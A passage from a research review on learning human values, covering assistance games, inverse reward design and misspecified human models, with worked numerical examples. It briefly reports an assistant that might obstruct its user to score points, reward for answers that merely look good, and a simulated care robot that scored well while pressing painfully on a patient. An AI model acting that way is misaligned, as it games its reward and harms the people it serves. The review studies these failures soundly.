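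Giving the robot a human model that predicted people's routes better did not help. Milli and Dragan show with a small numerical example that a model can be better at predicting behaviour but worse at inferring what people want. Their numbers can be retold with nine cooks. Three want salad, of whom two fetch spinach and one waits. Six want soup, of whom four fetch a saucepan and two wait. One model gets these proportions right. Another predicts worse because it reverses the proportions for soup, with four cooks waiting and two fetching a saucepan. Under both models, only waiting is ambiguous, since only soup cooks fetch a saucepan and only salad cooks fetch spinach. If the robot assumes the two dishes are equally popular, the accurate model gives even odds that a waiting cook wants soup. The inaccurate model gives odds of two to one, which is correct, because its error happens to cancel the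 robot's mistake about how popular soup is. The example shows that engineers cannot judge how well a robot understands what people want by how well it predicts their movements, though it does not show that accurate models are bad for inference in general.

In a later reply, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) give a different argument for pragmatic robots, which is that a literal robot can leave a person unable to correct it. In their example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. The target is either a side shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a mixed shape, which needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Suppose the robot gives the side shape a probability of 0.2.

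The person wants the side shape, so she puts her block at the side. The literal robot assumes that someone who wanted the mixed shape would do the same half the time, so it raises the probability of the side shape only to a third. It then puts its block on top, which is wrong. Her only other move, putting her block on top, would also be wrong. If the robot's initial probability for the side shape is below a third, nothing she does will get that shape built, and assuming that she is more rational doesn't help.

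A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted the mixed shape would have started on top, because that leaves no doubt about the goal. It therefore takes a block at the side to mean the side shape, whatever it believed before. Starting on top takes no extra effort, since the mixed shape can be built in either order. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that in games where every goal has its own signal and no signal takes extra effort, one round of such reasoning gives the best possible result. It also takes little computation.

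This reply does not refute Milli and Dragan, whose ranking holds in the block game too. If one person in five wants the side shape and everyone acts rationally, the pairs succeed this often:

| | Person acts as if alone | Person teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 80% | 80% |
| Pragmatic robot | 60% | 100% |

The pragmatic robot does worst when people ignore it, because half of those who want the mixed shape start at the side and mislead it. But they can learn to start on top, whereas those who want the side shape can do nothing to help a literal robot understand them. Which assumption is better therefore depends partly on whether people will use the robot long enough to learn how it interprets them. A household robot's owner probably will, but a pedestrian who meets a driverless car once will not. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac have not tested their robot with people, and people in a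 real kitchen will often lack a free and distinct signal for everything they might want.

### Robots that explain themselves

A person can teach a robot well only if she knows what it has misunderstood. Fisac and colleagues assume that she can infer this from its behaviour. *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people can do this and whether explanations help.

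Their participants played a game in which they commanded three robot scouts crossing an unknown map. The scouts could save time, investigate suspicious devices, explore or collect resources. Each participant received percentages for how much each of these goals mattered, and the scouts could not see them. In each round the scouts proposed three moves, and the participant accepted or rejected each one. To interpret the answers, the scouts assumed that people accept proposals that serve their goals. They also assumed that people choose answers that will move the scouts' estimate of the percentages closer to the truth, which is a form of pragmatic inference.

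Yuan and colleagues divided the 135 participants equally into three groups. One saw only the proposals, one also saw a sentence on the main benefit of each, and one saw a fuller account of benefits, drawbacks and the scouts' current priorities. They measured how well the scouts' ranking of the four goals matched the true ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. The scouts reached 0.2 with proposals only, 0.4 with brief explanations and 0.5 with full ones. If no goals tie, 0.5 means three-quarters of the pairs of goals are in the right order. The scouts' estimates settled about a quarter of the way through the game.

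Participants also had to estimate the scouts' priorities. Those who saw only proposals did not improve over about 15 rounds of giving feedback. Those who saw full explanations were the most accurate, and their estimates settled halfway through the game, compared with three quarters of the way through for those who saw brief ones. Watching a robot act was not enough to learn what it was trying to do, which is a problem for any method that relies on people to infer a robot's beliefs unaided.

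The scouts learned in the same way in all three groups, so the experiment is good evidence that explanations helped, but it did not test whether pragmatic inference did. The researchers also gave participants their goals as percentages, so their wishes were much more clearly defined than most people's. Better mutual understanding did not make people trust the scouts more, and Yuan and colleagues suggest this may be because the scouts always reached their destination eventually.

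### Larger games

For years, the main objection to assistance games was that nobody could solve any but the smallest. The original method had to consider every rule that assigns an action to each thing the person might want. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a kitchen with two recipes and four possible actions for each player. At every step there are 4² rules for the person and 4 actions for the robot, or 64 combinations. With ten recipes there would be more than four million. Because the person knows everything relevant, the planner can instead compute her response to each robot plan directly and skip the other rules. That leaves 4 options per step, however many recipes there are. The new method also lets the planner assume the person is noisily rational, while the original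 required her to be perfectly rational.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that helps a player build a house in a version of Minecraft, a video game in which people build with cubes. Only the player can see the plan of the house. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, compared with fewer than 20 possible goals in earlier work. The player and the assistant both gain a point for each block correctly placed or removed and lose one for each mistake.

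A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm failed at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such an assistant might obstruct the player to place the blocks itself. Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting from acting. It uses a neural network to predict which block belongs in each position and what the player will do next, then uses those predictions to search through possible moves and choose an action.

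The method also needs a simulated human player to train the assistant with, and the choice of player affected how helpful the assistant was. After ten minutes, real people had finished 80% of the house. Simulated players that maximised reward had finished at least 99%, while the best imitation of recorded players had finished 41%. A model that combined imitation with planning reached about 75%, and assistants trained with this kind of model were the most helpful.

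With that simulated player, the AssistanceZero assistant built about 26% of the house and saved the player around 65 of 245 actions. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert, much as companies first train chatbots, built 3% and saved four or five actions. Real players rated the AssistanceZero assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitating assistant at 1.7 and a human expert at 4.0. Players particularly liked that when they corrected the AssistanceZero assistant by breaking one or two misplaced blocks, it removed the others.

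This is the best evidence so far that assistance games can produce useful helpers, but the method solves only the robot's half of the game. The simulated player follows a fixed policy and does not adapt its teaching to what the assistant believes, so the method does not find the equilibrium that interested Fisac and colleagues. Some of the recordings used to build the player model show people working with a human assistant, so the model may have picked up some of their teaching habits. The player's goal is also a complete plan of a house, which is much simpler than a set of values.

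Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way, with chat messages as the moves. Developers usually train these models partly on people's ratings of answers, which rewards answers that merely look good. In an assistance game, a second model given the user's real task would judge the whole conversation. An assistant that didn't know the task would then have a reason to ask questions, and fooling the user would not be rewarded. This works only if the judge can recognise success, which is easier for a program with hidden tests than for career advice.

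In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give the first efficient algorithms with a performance guarantee for repeated games between a person and an assistant in which what the person wants changes from round to round. The pair's average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false. Progress can be slow, because halving the remaining shortfall from that 63% level takes roughly sixteen times as many rounds, or four times as many if the players agree on a code beforehand.

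The guarantee holds only if the person follows a prescribed learning algorithm and the assistant sees the reward after every round, as if she always reported exactly how satisfied she was. Her wants may change, but the changes must not depend on what the assistant does. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that learning faces fundamental limits without this last condition. Real assistants may well break it, because people's tastes often depend on what they have been offered.

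### Values that nobody has shown

However well a robot learns from working with someone, it will see only a small sample of her values and have to predict the rest. De Font-Reaulx calls this the value generalization problem. In some areas, data about other people solves it. Spotify can recommend a band that a listener has never heard because many people with similar tastes have heard it. But there is no such data for a new technology or an unprecedented disaster, and an AI will face such outcomes more often as it becomes more capable.

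De Font-Reaulx's answer is that values explain one another. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin would not want a scorpion in the bedroom, because the cousin presumably values health and a scorpion threatens it. A machine could reason in the same way, inferring values from other values as well as from actions. He proposes that the value of an outcome o is

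V(o) = r(o) + the sum of Impact(o, x) over every outcome x that o affects,

where r(o) is what o is worth for its own sake. Impact(o, x) is the difference that o makes, in the person's own view, to the expected value of x.

His example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. Suppose that having flu is worth −100 to her and avoiding it 0, and that she believes the vaccine cuts her risk from 10% to 4%. Her expected value is −10 without the vaccine and −4 with it, so the impact of being vaccinated is 6. If the injection itself is worth −2 to her, the total is 4, so she gets vaccinated. A robot that knew how she felt about flu and what she believed about vaccines could predict this without having seen her visit a clinic. A standard reward function would record only that she values being vaccinated, not why, so a robot using it could not work out that she would also welcome a nasal spray that gave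 the same protection.

The argument works well for wishes that nobody thinks to mention, such as keeping the sandwich-maker's knife away from the user's face. A machine could infer this wish if it knew that people value their safety and how they judge threats to it. De Font-Reaulx makes the same point about catastrophes. People's dislike of them should be easy to predict, because catastrophes would destroy so much else that people value.

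Reasoning in the other direction, from actions to values, is less reliable. Miriam's vaccination suggests that she wants to avoid flu, but she may be protecting her grandmother or obeying her employer. The same problem arose with Ben's anchovies, though that case involved a can rather than a value. The scorpion is an easy case because almost everyone values health and believes that scorpions threaten it, but the prediction still fails for someone who keeps scorpions as pets.

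The chain of reasons also has to end somewhere. De Font-Reaulx quotes Hume's observation that a man who exercises for his health, and wants health because sickness is painful, can give no further reason for hating pain. A robot cannot derive such basic values from other values, so it has to learn them from the person or assume that she is like everyone else. Many ordinary decisions depend on how she weighs one value against another. A car may correctly infer that its passenger wants to arrive on time and to have a smooth ride, but it cannot work out from this how many minutes she would give up for a smoother ride. If it has never seen her choose between punctuality and comfort, it will have to ask.

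## Inverse reward design

Most machines maximise a reward function that an engineer wrote, including the parts the engineer got wrong, rather than learning what people want by watching them. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed treating the written function as evidence of what the designer really wants, without trusting it completely. They call the written function the proxy reward and what the designer wants the true reward. The machine therefore has to model the mind of another person, the designer, whose wishes and beliefs led her to write the proxy.

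The designer's beliefs matter because she wrote the proxy with particular situations in mind. In an example from the conference abstract of *Inverse Reward Design*, a designer thinks about clean roads, and her car then drives too fast on snowy ones. More testing would help, but good driving depends on the region, the weather and the kind of road, as *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, and nobody can test every combination. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research, Dylan Hadfield-Menell compared the robot to an employee, who needs to know what circumstances the boss was imagining to interpret an instruction properly. He described the method as a two-turn assistance game in which the designer writes a reward function for one environment and the robot then acts in another.

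### From the proxy to the true reward

The method rests on one assumption, which is that a designer tends to choose a proxy that makes the robot behave well, by the true reward, in the training environment. The robot turns this into probabilities as follows:

1. For each proxy p that the designer might have written, it works out how it would have behaved in the training environment if it had maximised p.
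2. It scores that behaviour by a candidate for the true reward, r. Call the score V(p, r).
3. It assumes that the designer is noisily rational, so the probability that she writes p when she wants r is P(p | r) = exp(β × V(p, r)) / Z(r). Here Z(r) is the sum of exp(β × V(p′, r)) over every proxy p′ she could have written.
4. It applies Bayes' rule: P(r | p) ∝ P(p | r) × P(r).

This is the same formula as for the pedestrian at the kerb, with reward functions in place of steps. The coefficient β now measures how well the designer writes reward functions.

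Suppose that in testing, a car could reach its destination over a gravel road or by a detour with a reward of −2. The designer could write a proxy that sends the car over the gravel or one that sends it on the detour, and she writes the second. The car starts with equal probabilities for three possible true weights for gravel, −10, 0 and +1. The detour touches no gravel, so its reward is −2 under all three weights, and the numerator of the likelihood doesn't change. The denominator does change, because it also includes the gravel route, whose reward depends on the weight. With β at 1, a designer whose true weight was −10 would almost always choose the detour, while one whose weight was 0 would choose it 12% of the time and one whose weight was +1 only 5% of the time. After updating, the car's probabilities for the three weights are about 0.86, 0.10 and 0.04.

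All of that information came from the normalising term Z, which also makes the method computationally demanding. To compute Z, the robot has to solve a planning problem for every proxy the designer could have written. With six features and ten possible weights for each, there would be a million proxies.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One sums the term over a random sample of proxies. The other sums over possible paths instead, which amounts to treating the proxy as a set of demonstrations. The robot works out what the proxy would make it do in the training environment, treats that behaviour as if a person had demonstrated it β times, and runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The value of β increases with the robot's trust in the designer.

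### The flooded road

Now suppose that engineers tested the car only on dry roads. Its proxy gives floodwater a weight of 0 because the designer never thought about it. After deployment, the car comes to a flooded street, where a detour would lower its score by 2. The true weight of floodwater might be −10, if water ruins the engine, or 0, or even +1, if a shallow puddle rinses the wheels. No route in testing contained any water, so every proxy earns the same score there under all three weights. If the car starts out treating the three weights as equally likely, it still does after seeing the proxy.

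| How the car plans | Value of driving through | Value of the detour | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the proxy literally | 0 | −2 | Drives through |
| Averages over the three weights | −3 | −2 | Detours |
| Assumes the worst of the three | −10 | −2 | Detours |

Averaging works here only because the possible harm is larger than the possible benefit. If the highest weight were +10 instead of +1, the average would be 0 and the car would drive into the water. Hadfield-Menell made the same point on the AXRP podcast, saying that, as far as the robot knows, something the designer never considered could be a magic carpet. The inference cannot correct this because it leaves the initial probabilities for floodwater unchanged. The NIPS 2017 conference published reviewers' comments alongside the paper, and one reviewer asked where those probabilities were supposed to come from.

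Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had their robot plan for the worst case. It samples reward functions that fit the evidence and picks the path with the highest worst-case reward across the sample. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that his first attempt at this "totally failed", and an example with two reward functions shows why. The first assigns −10 to the water and −2 to the detour, while the second assigns +1 and −2. In the worst case the water is worth −10 and the detour −2, so the car detours. Adding 20 to both of the first function's values doesn't change which path it ranks higher. But the water is now worth 10 or 1 and the detour 18 or −2, so the worst cases are 1 and −2, and the car drives into the water.

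The remedy is to choose one behaviour, require all the candidates to give it the same value, and measure everything else against it. The robot then falls back on that behaviour when it is unsure. If the options are to detour or drive through, the car does whichever one all the candidates value at 0. An engineer has to choose this behaviour, because the proxy gives no guidance in the situations where the robot is unsure. The options Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried included staying at the starting point and imitating the robot's behaviour in training. Imitation worked best in their tests, probably because the new maps resembled the old ones.

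Worst-case planning also departs from the usual advice to maximise expected reward, as AXRP's interviewer objected. Hadfield-Menell replied that it allows for catastrophes without specifying how likely each one is. That is reasonable, but it means that some of the robot's caution about floodwater comes from its engineers' general knowledge that surprises can be disastrous, rather than from what it has inferred about the designer.

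### Lavaland

The experiments used a grid of squares called Lavaland. The designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The robot then moves to maps where 5% of the squares are lava, which the designer forgot existed. The Future of Life Institute's *Deep Safety* summarises the inference: reward functions that avoid lava, ignore it or seek it out are equally likely, since they all lead to the same behaviour in training.

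Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran four versions and measured how often the robot entered lava. In the simplest, the robot had a separate indicator for each kind of terrain, including lava. In the second, it had two sensors that always agreed in training, but on the new maps one mistook lava for grass and the other mistook it for the target. A robot that takes its proxy literally may head for the lava if the proxy relies on the sensor that mistakes lava for the target. A robot using inverse reward design can infer that a proxy based on the other sensor would have done just as well in training, so it goes to a target on which both sensors agree.

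The other two versions were harder because the robot had no indicator for lava, only fifty numbers describing each square. The designer wanted to award 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one version she fitted a formula that predicted these rewards directly from the numbers. In the other she trained a classifier to label each square as one of the three terrains she knew about, then assigned each label its reward.

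The cautious robot avoided lava reliably in the two simple versions and almost as well with the fitted formula. Both robots did much worse with the classifier, which had to assign lava to a terrain type it knew and sometimes labeled it as the target. These results show that the inference and the planning work together, at least on small maps. They cannot show that designers behave as the method assumes, because the researchers picked the proxies at random in the simple versions and fixed the rewards themselves in the others, instead of having designers write them.

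### Whether designers do well in training

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 30 experts in reinforcement learning to train an agent on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent had to stay fed for as much of the time as possible, but it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. The experts had to choose just four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, but 53% of them wrote a reward function whose best policy was significantly different from what they intended. They tended to score how good each situation was in itself, but the algorithm adds up the scores, so enough small rewards for not being thirsty can make it worthwhile for the agent to stay by the water.

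Booth and colleagues regard this as support for inverse reward design, since it confirms that a written reward is not a reliable statement of the task. It also creates a difficulty for the method, because 68% of the experts had fitted their rewards to a particular learning algorithm or its settings. An expert may keep adjusting the numbers until an algorithm that never finds the best policy happens to behave well. A robot that assumes she was designing for a near-perfect planner will then calculate the wrong training behaviour in step 1 and infer that she liked behaviour she never saw.

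A reward function for driving is unlikely to be easier to design than one for fetching food and water. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied eight simple checks to published reward functions for driverless cars and found flaws in nearly all of them.

The method copes better with another common habit, which is giving points along the way and not just for success. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), 10 of the 11 participants chose these dense rewards when they tuned rewards for landing a simulated spacecraft. Designers often add such points to help an algorithm learn, and may not want each rewarded thing for its own sake. Inverse reward design doesn't assume that they do, because it considers only the behaviour that the points produced.

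A designer can also approve behaviour without noticing what is wrong with it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tested systems in which a language model writes a reward function, trains a simulated robot with it and revises it. One robot learned to scratch a patient's itch and scored well on the task's standard reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. Two of the researchers watched recordings and rated whether the robots had completed their tasks. Their ratings correlated at 0.78 with the official scores for simple jobs like pressing a button, but at only 0.36 for helping patients, where viewers cannot see how hard the robot is pressing. Inverse reward design allows for things the designer never tested, but if she watched the scratching and approved it, the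 robot would count her approval as evidence that she wanted that behaviour.

### Missing features and excessive caution

The car can be cautious about floodwater only if its sensors register the water as something new. If they register it as wet asphalt, which the designer did test, the car will have little uncertainty about the weight and will drive in. The method can also fail if it assumes the wrong form for the reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of features, and they warn that if the features were the red, green and blue values of each square, probably no weighted sum would represent the designer's wishes well. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) reports simulations in which wrongly assuming a weighted sum left the robot with little uncertainty but poor performance. Worst-case planning offers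 no protection against this error, because the true reward is not among the cases the robot considers.

A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid "a giant pot of gold" as well as lava, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede. Suppose a car meets a hundred unfamiliar things in a year and loses 2 points of reward by avoiding each one, or 200 in total. Avoiding them all was right if one of them would have lost it 1,000 points, but if one would have lost it 10 and the rest were harmless, the car would have done far better to ignore them all. The worst case that the engineer includes also determines how large a detour the car will accept. If the worst case is −10, the car will drive through the flood rather than take a detour that loses 12 points. If it is −1,000, the car will accept almost any detour, and it may be unable to move at all if every route contains something new.

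### Asking the designer

The most promising response to both problems is to use the robot's uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer. Mindermann and colleagues give the example of Alice, who is designing an assistant that buys flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. In testing, the assistant picks the $7 nonstop flight she wants, so she doesn't notice that she forgot to penalise overnight flights. Inverse reward design can identify that her opinion of overnight flights is unknown, but can't determine what it is. Their method asks her to choose between two reward functions, one that would buy a $6 overnight flight and another that would buy an $8 daytime flight. The overnight flight is as bad to her as a $9 daytime flight, so she picks the second function, and the assistant learns that she dislikes flying overnight.

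In a simulation with 100 flights and 20 features, small sets of options like this led to better choices than the original method after as few as five answers. Small sets also make the normalising term quick to compute, since the assistant only has to sum over the functions it offered. But the people answering were simulated. Mindermann and colleagues also acknowledge that no question about the training environment can reveal the weight of something absent from it. The car cannot learn about floodwater by asking its designer to compare dry roads, whereas Alice's assistant can ask about overnight flights because some were on sale.

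He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, have the robot propose new environments instead. Their simulated car has to merge into the leftmost lane among other cars and traffic cones. Each time the designer writes a proxy reward, the car looks for the road layout from which it would learn the most about the true reward, and the designer then writes a proxy that works there too. Fourteen robotics experts tested this method against random layouts and layouts chosen for being crowded. Their final reward functions led to the fewest faults, such as collisions or leaving the road, when the car chose the layouts. Some of the most useful layouts looked easy, including a nearly empty road on which the car crashed. Others produced near misses, which an automatic test for collisions would not have flagged.

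*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate proxy reward for each environment instead of one function that suits them all. The robot then combines the proxies as independent evidence about the same true reward. He and Dragan say this is less of a burden on the designer. Still, the car can propose a flooded road only if someone has put floods in the simulator.

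*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) identifies a limit on what any such method can achieve. It treats the proxy as constructed from a message about the true reward, and a message of k bits can carry at most k bits of information about what the designer wants. Distinguishing three equally likely weights for floodwater takes about 1.6 bits, so a thousand such features would take about 1,600. The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a fixed, outcome-based objective will cause a catastrophe unless the message is impractically long. This theorem does not straightforwardly apply to a robot that keeps asking questions, because its objective is not fixed. But the limit on information still applies, and reasoning about a designer who never considered floodwater will not reveal whether she minds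 it.

Questions may also help designers discover what they want. Inverse reward design assumes that the designer already knows the true reward, at least implicitly. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) uses the term "specification uncertainty" for cases where someone could write down their preferences given enough time but does not yet know which specification would capture them.

### Which theory of mind this is

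In inverse reward design, the robot attributes to the designer a goal and two beliefs, one about where the robot will operate and one about how it will respond to what she writes. The first belief proves false when the car reaches the flood. The method therefore belongs to the second of the three levels described at the start, in which the robot attributes beliefs that may be false. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that the situations a person had in mind are a "core piece of cognitive state" for the robot to estimate. The method also partly reaches the third level, because the robot reasons about a designer who is herself predicting a robot. But the robot she imagines takes her literally and does not model her beliefs, so the recursion goes no further.

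"Theory of mind" is a generous name for this in one respect, because the robot in Lavaland never had to infer what the designer had in mind. The researchers gave it the training map, whereas a child who hears the story about Sally has to work out what Sally believes from what Sally has seen. A sceptic could add that a much simpler rule, to avoid anything that did not appear in testing, would also keep the car out of the water without any model of a designer.

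The simple rule and inverse reward design give different answers when the designer saw something in testing but never had to make a decision about it. Suppose the flights Alice tested included some overnight ones, all far too expensive for the assistant to choose. The simple rule would allow the assistant to buy a cheap overnight flight, because overnight flights appeared in testing. Inverse reward design would leave open whether Alice minds flying overnight, because she would have been satisfied with the same proxy either way. This requires separating what she wanted from what she had reason to think about, which is enough to make the name fair, even though engineers supply one of the beliefs.

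However, inverse reward design models only the designer's mind. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) studies practitioners who choose reward functions to satisfy someone else, such as an expert in the task. A car's designer must similarly satisfy its passengers, and if she misunderstands what they want, the car will reproduce her mistake even if it infers her true reward perfectly.

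## When the machine's model of people is wrong

A machine infers what people want using a model of how they behave, and that model is never perfectly accurate. The mismatch between the model and people's actual behavior, called misspecification, can make the machine's inferences badly wrong even if its observations are complete and correct.

Suppose a car has observed its owner's driving for a year and now has to drive for her. She always keeps a one-second gap to the vehicle in front. There are at least three explanations:

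| Explanation | What she wants | How she chooses | What her car should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| She likes small gaps | A short gap | Correctly | Keep about one second |
| She misjudges her stopping distance | To be able to stop in time | On a false belief that one second is enough | Leave a longer gap |
| She reliably does the opposite of what she wants | The longest gap possible | By picking the worst option | Leave as much room as it can |

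The third explanation is absurd, but it fits the observations as well as the others do. All of them predict the same gap, so other cars on the road do not need to choose among them, but her own car does.

### What behaviour cannot reveal

More observation will not settle the question. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) uses "planner" for whatever turns a person's wants into actions, including her errors and biases. If R is her reward function, p her planner and π her policy, then p(R) = π. Suppose a machine already knows π, so it can predict what she will do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann show that every reward function has some planner that turns it into π. They prove this by choosing the planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs π.

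A complete record of her behaviour therefore rules out no reward function. Telling her the true stopping distance and watching whether she drops back would not help, because if she does, she may have been mistaken before, or she may like small gaps until someone mentions stopping distances and large ones afterwards. The possible harm is also large, because whatever the machine does, there is some reward function that fits everything it has seen and under which its choice is at least half as bad as the worst mistake it could have made.

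The natural reply is that these explanations are contrived, and that the machine should prefer the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. Three odd explanations turn out to be very short:

- She wants nothing and just follows π.
- She wants to do exactly what she does in each situation, and does it.
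- She wants to avoid exactly what she does, and always picks the worst option.

Each needs only a program for π and a few extra lines. Any explanation that fits must produce π when its planner is applied to its reward function, so none can be much shorter. A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify how large each bias is and when it applies. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, for example, digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

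Preferring simpler explanations also doesn't rule out the possibility that a driver does the opposite of what she wants. Let −p be the planner that treats every reward function as if its signs were reversed. Then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R, and the program is longer by only two minus signs. So for every sensible explanation of someone's behaviour, there is an almost equally simple one in which she wants the opposite.

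Parts of this argument are less secure than the one-line proof. Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, one that can express operations like negation briefly. They also conjecture that sensible explanations are longer, and support this with evidence about how complicated human biases are. But the sign reversal does not depend on that conjecture, and it is enough to show that a preference for simplicity cannot identify what someone wants.

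The theorem supports the fourth premise, that inferring wants requires assumptions about how minds produce behaviour. It also means that a machine cannot learn its whole theory of mind by observing behaviour, because every account of the planner can be made to fit what the machine observes. The machine also needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, so named because they concern what counts as a reasonable want or a mistake. People often agree about who is being irrational, so they must share some assumptions of this kind that they did not learn from observation alone.

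Another source of evidence is the process that produces the behaviour. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice holds a strong poker hand and calls while Bob is betting confidently. She may want the money and think, from her cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob to win, to flatter him, and think, from his confidence, that he will. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could check whether the program estimated the chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's manner. But the observer would first have to know what the program's variables stood for, and the equivalent is much harder to work out for a human brain.

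### Learning people's biases from data

Modest assumptions can considerably narrow the possible explanations. If the car assumes that its owner usually gets closer to what she wants than to its opposite, it can discard the third explanation. It could distinguish between the other two by observing her in a task where her goal is known. Suppose she keeps braking too late in an emergency-braking course, where she plainly wants to stop before the barrier. If she misjudges distances in the same way on the motorway, her one-second gap is probably a mistake.

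Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a machine could learn a person's planner from data under assumptions like these. They worried about machines that assume the wrong bias. For example, a student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but she has underestimated the work and misses the deadline after several late nights. A machine that instead assumes she overvalues short-term rewards might infer that she enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that she can write it again.

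The experiment simulated twelve kinds of people moving through small mazes with rewards in some squares. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, easily tempted by nearby rewards, or wrong about how often they would slip. Half also chose with some randomness. A neural network had to learn how each kind of person planned, assuming they planned the same way in every maze. One version received the person's reward function for 7,000 of the 8,000 mazes. Another received none, but started as a nearly perfect planner and then adjusted to the data. The table shows the share of the available reward that a planner could collect using each method's inferred reward function, averaged over the twelve kinds of people.

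| Method | Share of available reward |
|---|---|
| Assume perfect rationality | 67% |
| Assume noisy rationality | 80% |
| Learn the planner, with known wants in most mazes | 90% |
| Learn the planner, starting from near-perfect planning | 86% |
| Learn the planner from scratch | 3% |

The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. The network that learned from scratch predicted people's actions best, but the wants it inferred were almost worthless. In new mazes it correctly predicted 72% of a perfect planner's actions, compared with 64% for the network that started from near-perfect planning. Milli and Dragan's example of the cooks illustrates a similar problem, but the gap between predicting actions and inferring wants is far larger here.

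Shah and colleagues were nevertheless cautious about learned planners, because the network only approximated planning. When the simulated person planned perfectly, an exact planning method recovered 98% of the reward and the learned planners about 87%. They concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. Their full results favor learning more than this conclusion suggests, since the exact method recovered only 9% when the person was noisily rational, and 72% on average. An exact method is better if its assumptions about the person are nearly right, but it can fail badly if they are not. The study also used only simulated people, and real people may not carry the same bias from one task to another.

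A person's biases can make her preferences easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an example in which two rewards lie near a hole. A rational person walks away from the hole whichever reward she prefers, so her choice doesn't reveal which one that is. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the one she prefers. A machine that knows about her optimism can learn more from her than from the rational person, but one that assumes she is rational will misread her.

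### How much small errors matter

If every human model is somewhat wrong, it matters whether a small error in the model produces a small error in the inferred wants. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves both an encouraging and a discouraging result. The discouraging result holds for any task with continuous actions, such as choosing a gap. For any set of observations, there could be a person who differs arbitrarily little from the assumed model in every situation, but whose reward function the machine would get badly wrong. This person has to be very peculiar. If the car recorded gaps of 1.03 seconds, she would need a special attachment to gaps of almost exactly 1.03 seconds, but not to gaps of 1.02 or 1.04.

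The encouraging result excludes such people by assuming, roughly, that as a reward grows, an action that has become less attractive never becomes attractive again. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Under this condition,

expected squared error in the inferred reward ≤ (2/c) × D,

where D measures how far the model's predictions diverge from what the person does, and c is larger when her choices distinguish more sharply between possible reward functions. Halving D halves the limit on the error, so improving the human model is worthwhile.

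However, the limit can be very loose. Hong and colleagues also bound D for people who have false beliefs about the results of their actions, like the driver who misjudges her stopping distance. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, an error of just 0.01 in those beliefs allows D to be as large as 10. At that value, the model would typically assign the person's actual choices a probability about 22,000 times too low.

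Their experiments are more reassuring than the formula. They recorded ten people playing a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, then had a machine infer the pad's position from how the players flew. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. A model that assumed near-perfect flying therefore led to the wrong position, but the error shrank steadily as the researchers made the model more like the real players. This evidence is encouraging, but the case was easy because the machine had to infer only one number.

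*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion. Hong and colleagues measure error by how close two reward functions are numerically. Skalse and Abate object that two functions whose values are all tiny can be numerically close yet rank every policy in opposite orders. They instead compare how reward functions rank policies, and prove that, by this measure, even the slightest error about how much a person discounts later rewards can lead to a badly wrong inference.

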